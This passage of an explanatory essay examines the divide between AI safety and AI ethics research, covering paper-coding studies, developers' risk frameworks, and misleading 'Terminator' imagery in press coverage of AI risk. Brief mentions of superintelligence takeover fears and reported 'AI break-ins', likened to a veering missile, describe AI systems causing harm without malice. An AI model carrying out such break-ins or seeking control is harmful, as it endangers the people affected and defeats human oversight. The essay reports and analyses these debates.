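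Some harms do not fit clearly into either camp. Several of the studies that Silva and Oduro classified found that methods for making language models less toxic, or better aligned, harm some users, especially speakers of African American English. Attempts to make AI safer caused these harms, but the researchers who found them described them as problems of bias. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three described the harm in terms of safety. Silva and Oduro write as critics of the safety movement. Because their definitions class most research on social bias as ethics from the start, they coded the papers' vocabulary separately.

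The same division appears in company policy. The leading developers publish frameworks that set out which results would make them add safeguards or hold back a model. Most of these cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but have no such trigger for discrimination. NVIDIA's and Cohere's are exceptions. NVIDIA's refers "unlawful discrimination at scale" to an independent ethics committee, which shows that one framework can cover both kinds of risk.

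The pictures are a smaller problem, but they probably mislead more people. Jacobin illustrated Seymour's article with Arnold Schwarzenegger in *Terminator 2*. The Nation, which was urging readers to take the danger seriously, used a humanoid robot with Donald Trump's face. Marx describes the fear that a superintelligence might turn against its creators and wipe out or enslave them, and compares this to the plot of a science fiction blockbuster. These images all suggest an enemy. A sensible reader knows that software does not hate anyone, concludes there is nothing to fear, and never encounters the argument that an indifferent machine could be just as deadly.

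Biddle compares the AI break-ins to a guided missile that veers off course after launch, which is a good example of a machine that is dangerous without malice. But he then writes that people took the incidents as a sign of computers with "bad intentions", and he responds to that claim instead of the argument his comparison illustrates.

Not all coverage works this way. On WNYC's radio program *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate*, broadcast ten days after the resignation, the New Yorker writer Joshua Rothman spent about 20 minutes discussing how stories that exaggerate AI's power and stories that minimize it can both mislead people about the technology.

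### What the quarrel has clarified

The open quarrel has arguably also improved the arguments on both sides. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who would like more cooperation, accept that confrontation can be productive because it can show whose evidence people treat as authoritative and who gets to decide what counts as "real" safety work. They think it goes wrong when people attack each other's motives or dismiss a whole field as denying what AI can do.

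Their own data include a case where the dispute was useful. About a third of the papers that confront the other field, and about a third of those that try to bridge the gap, discuss how to teach AI human values, compared with roughly a tenth of the papers that do neither. Safety researchers had developed ways to train a model on people's preferences. Ethics researchers asked whose preferences those were, and whether values that people disagree about can be combined into a single target. Engineers can't answer that by improving the training method, but they also can't learn how to train a model from a theory of justice, so the researchers who bridge the gap use the safety field's methods to work on the ethics field's question.

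The critics' demand for evidence has also helped. Hoes and Gilardi would have had little reason to run their experiments if nobody had claimed that warnings of extinction distract people. People who fear a takeover can now point to particular incidents and to forecasts that will soon prove right or wrong, neither of which they had with the paperclip story. Some critics have become more precise too. Biddle's complaint is about one false report on one ship, which is specific enough for Congress to investigate, unlike the general claim that "AI has real harms".

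But few researchers take part in these exchanges. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that 59 of more than 3,500 papers tried to bridge the two fields. About a fifth of the papers that did not engage with the divide addressed technical subjects, such as making models robust against attack. They found no papers on these subjects that tried to bridge the divide or argued over it.
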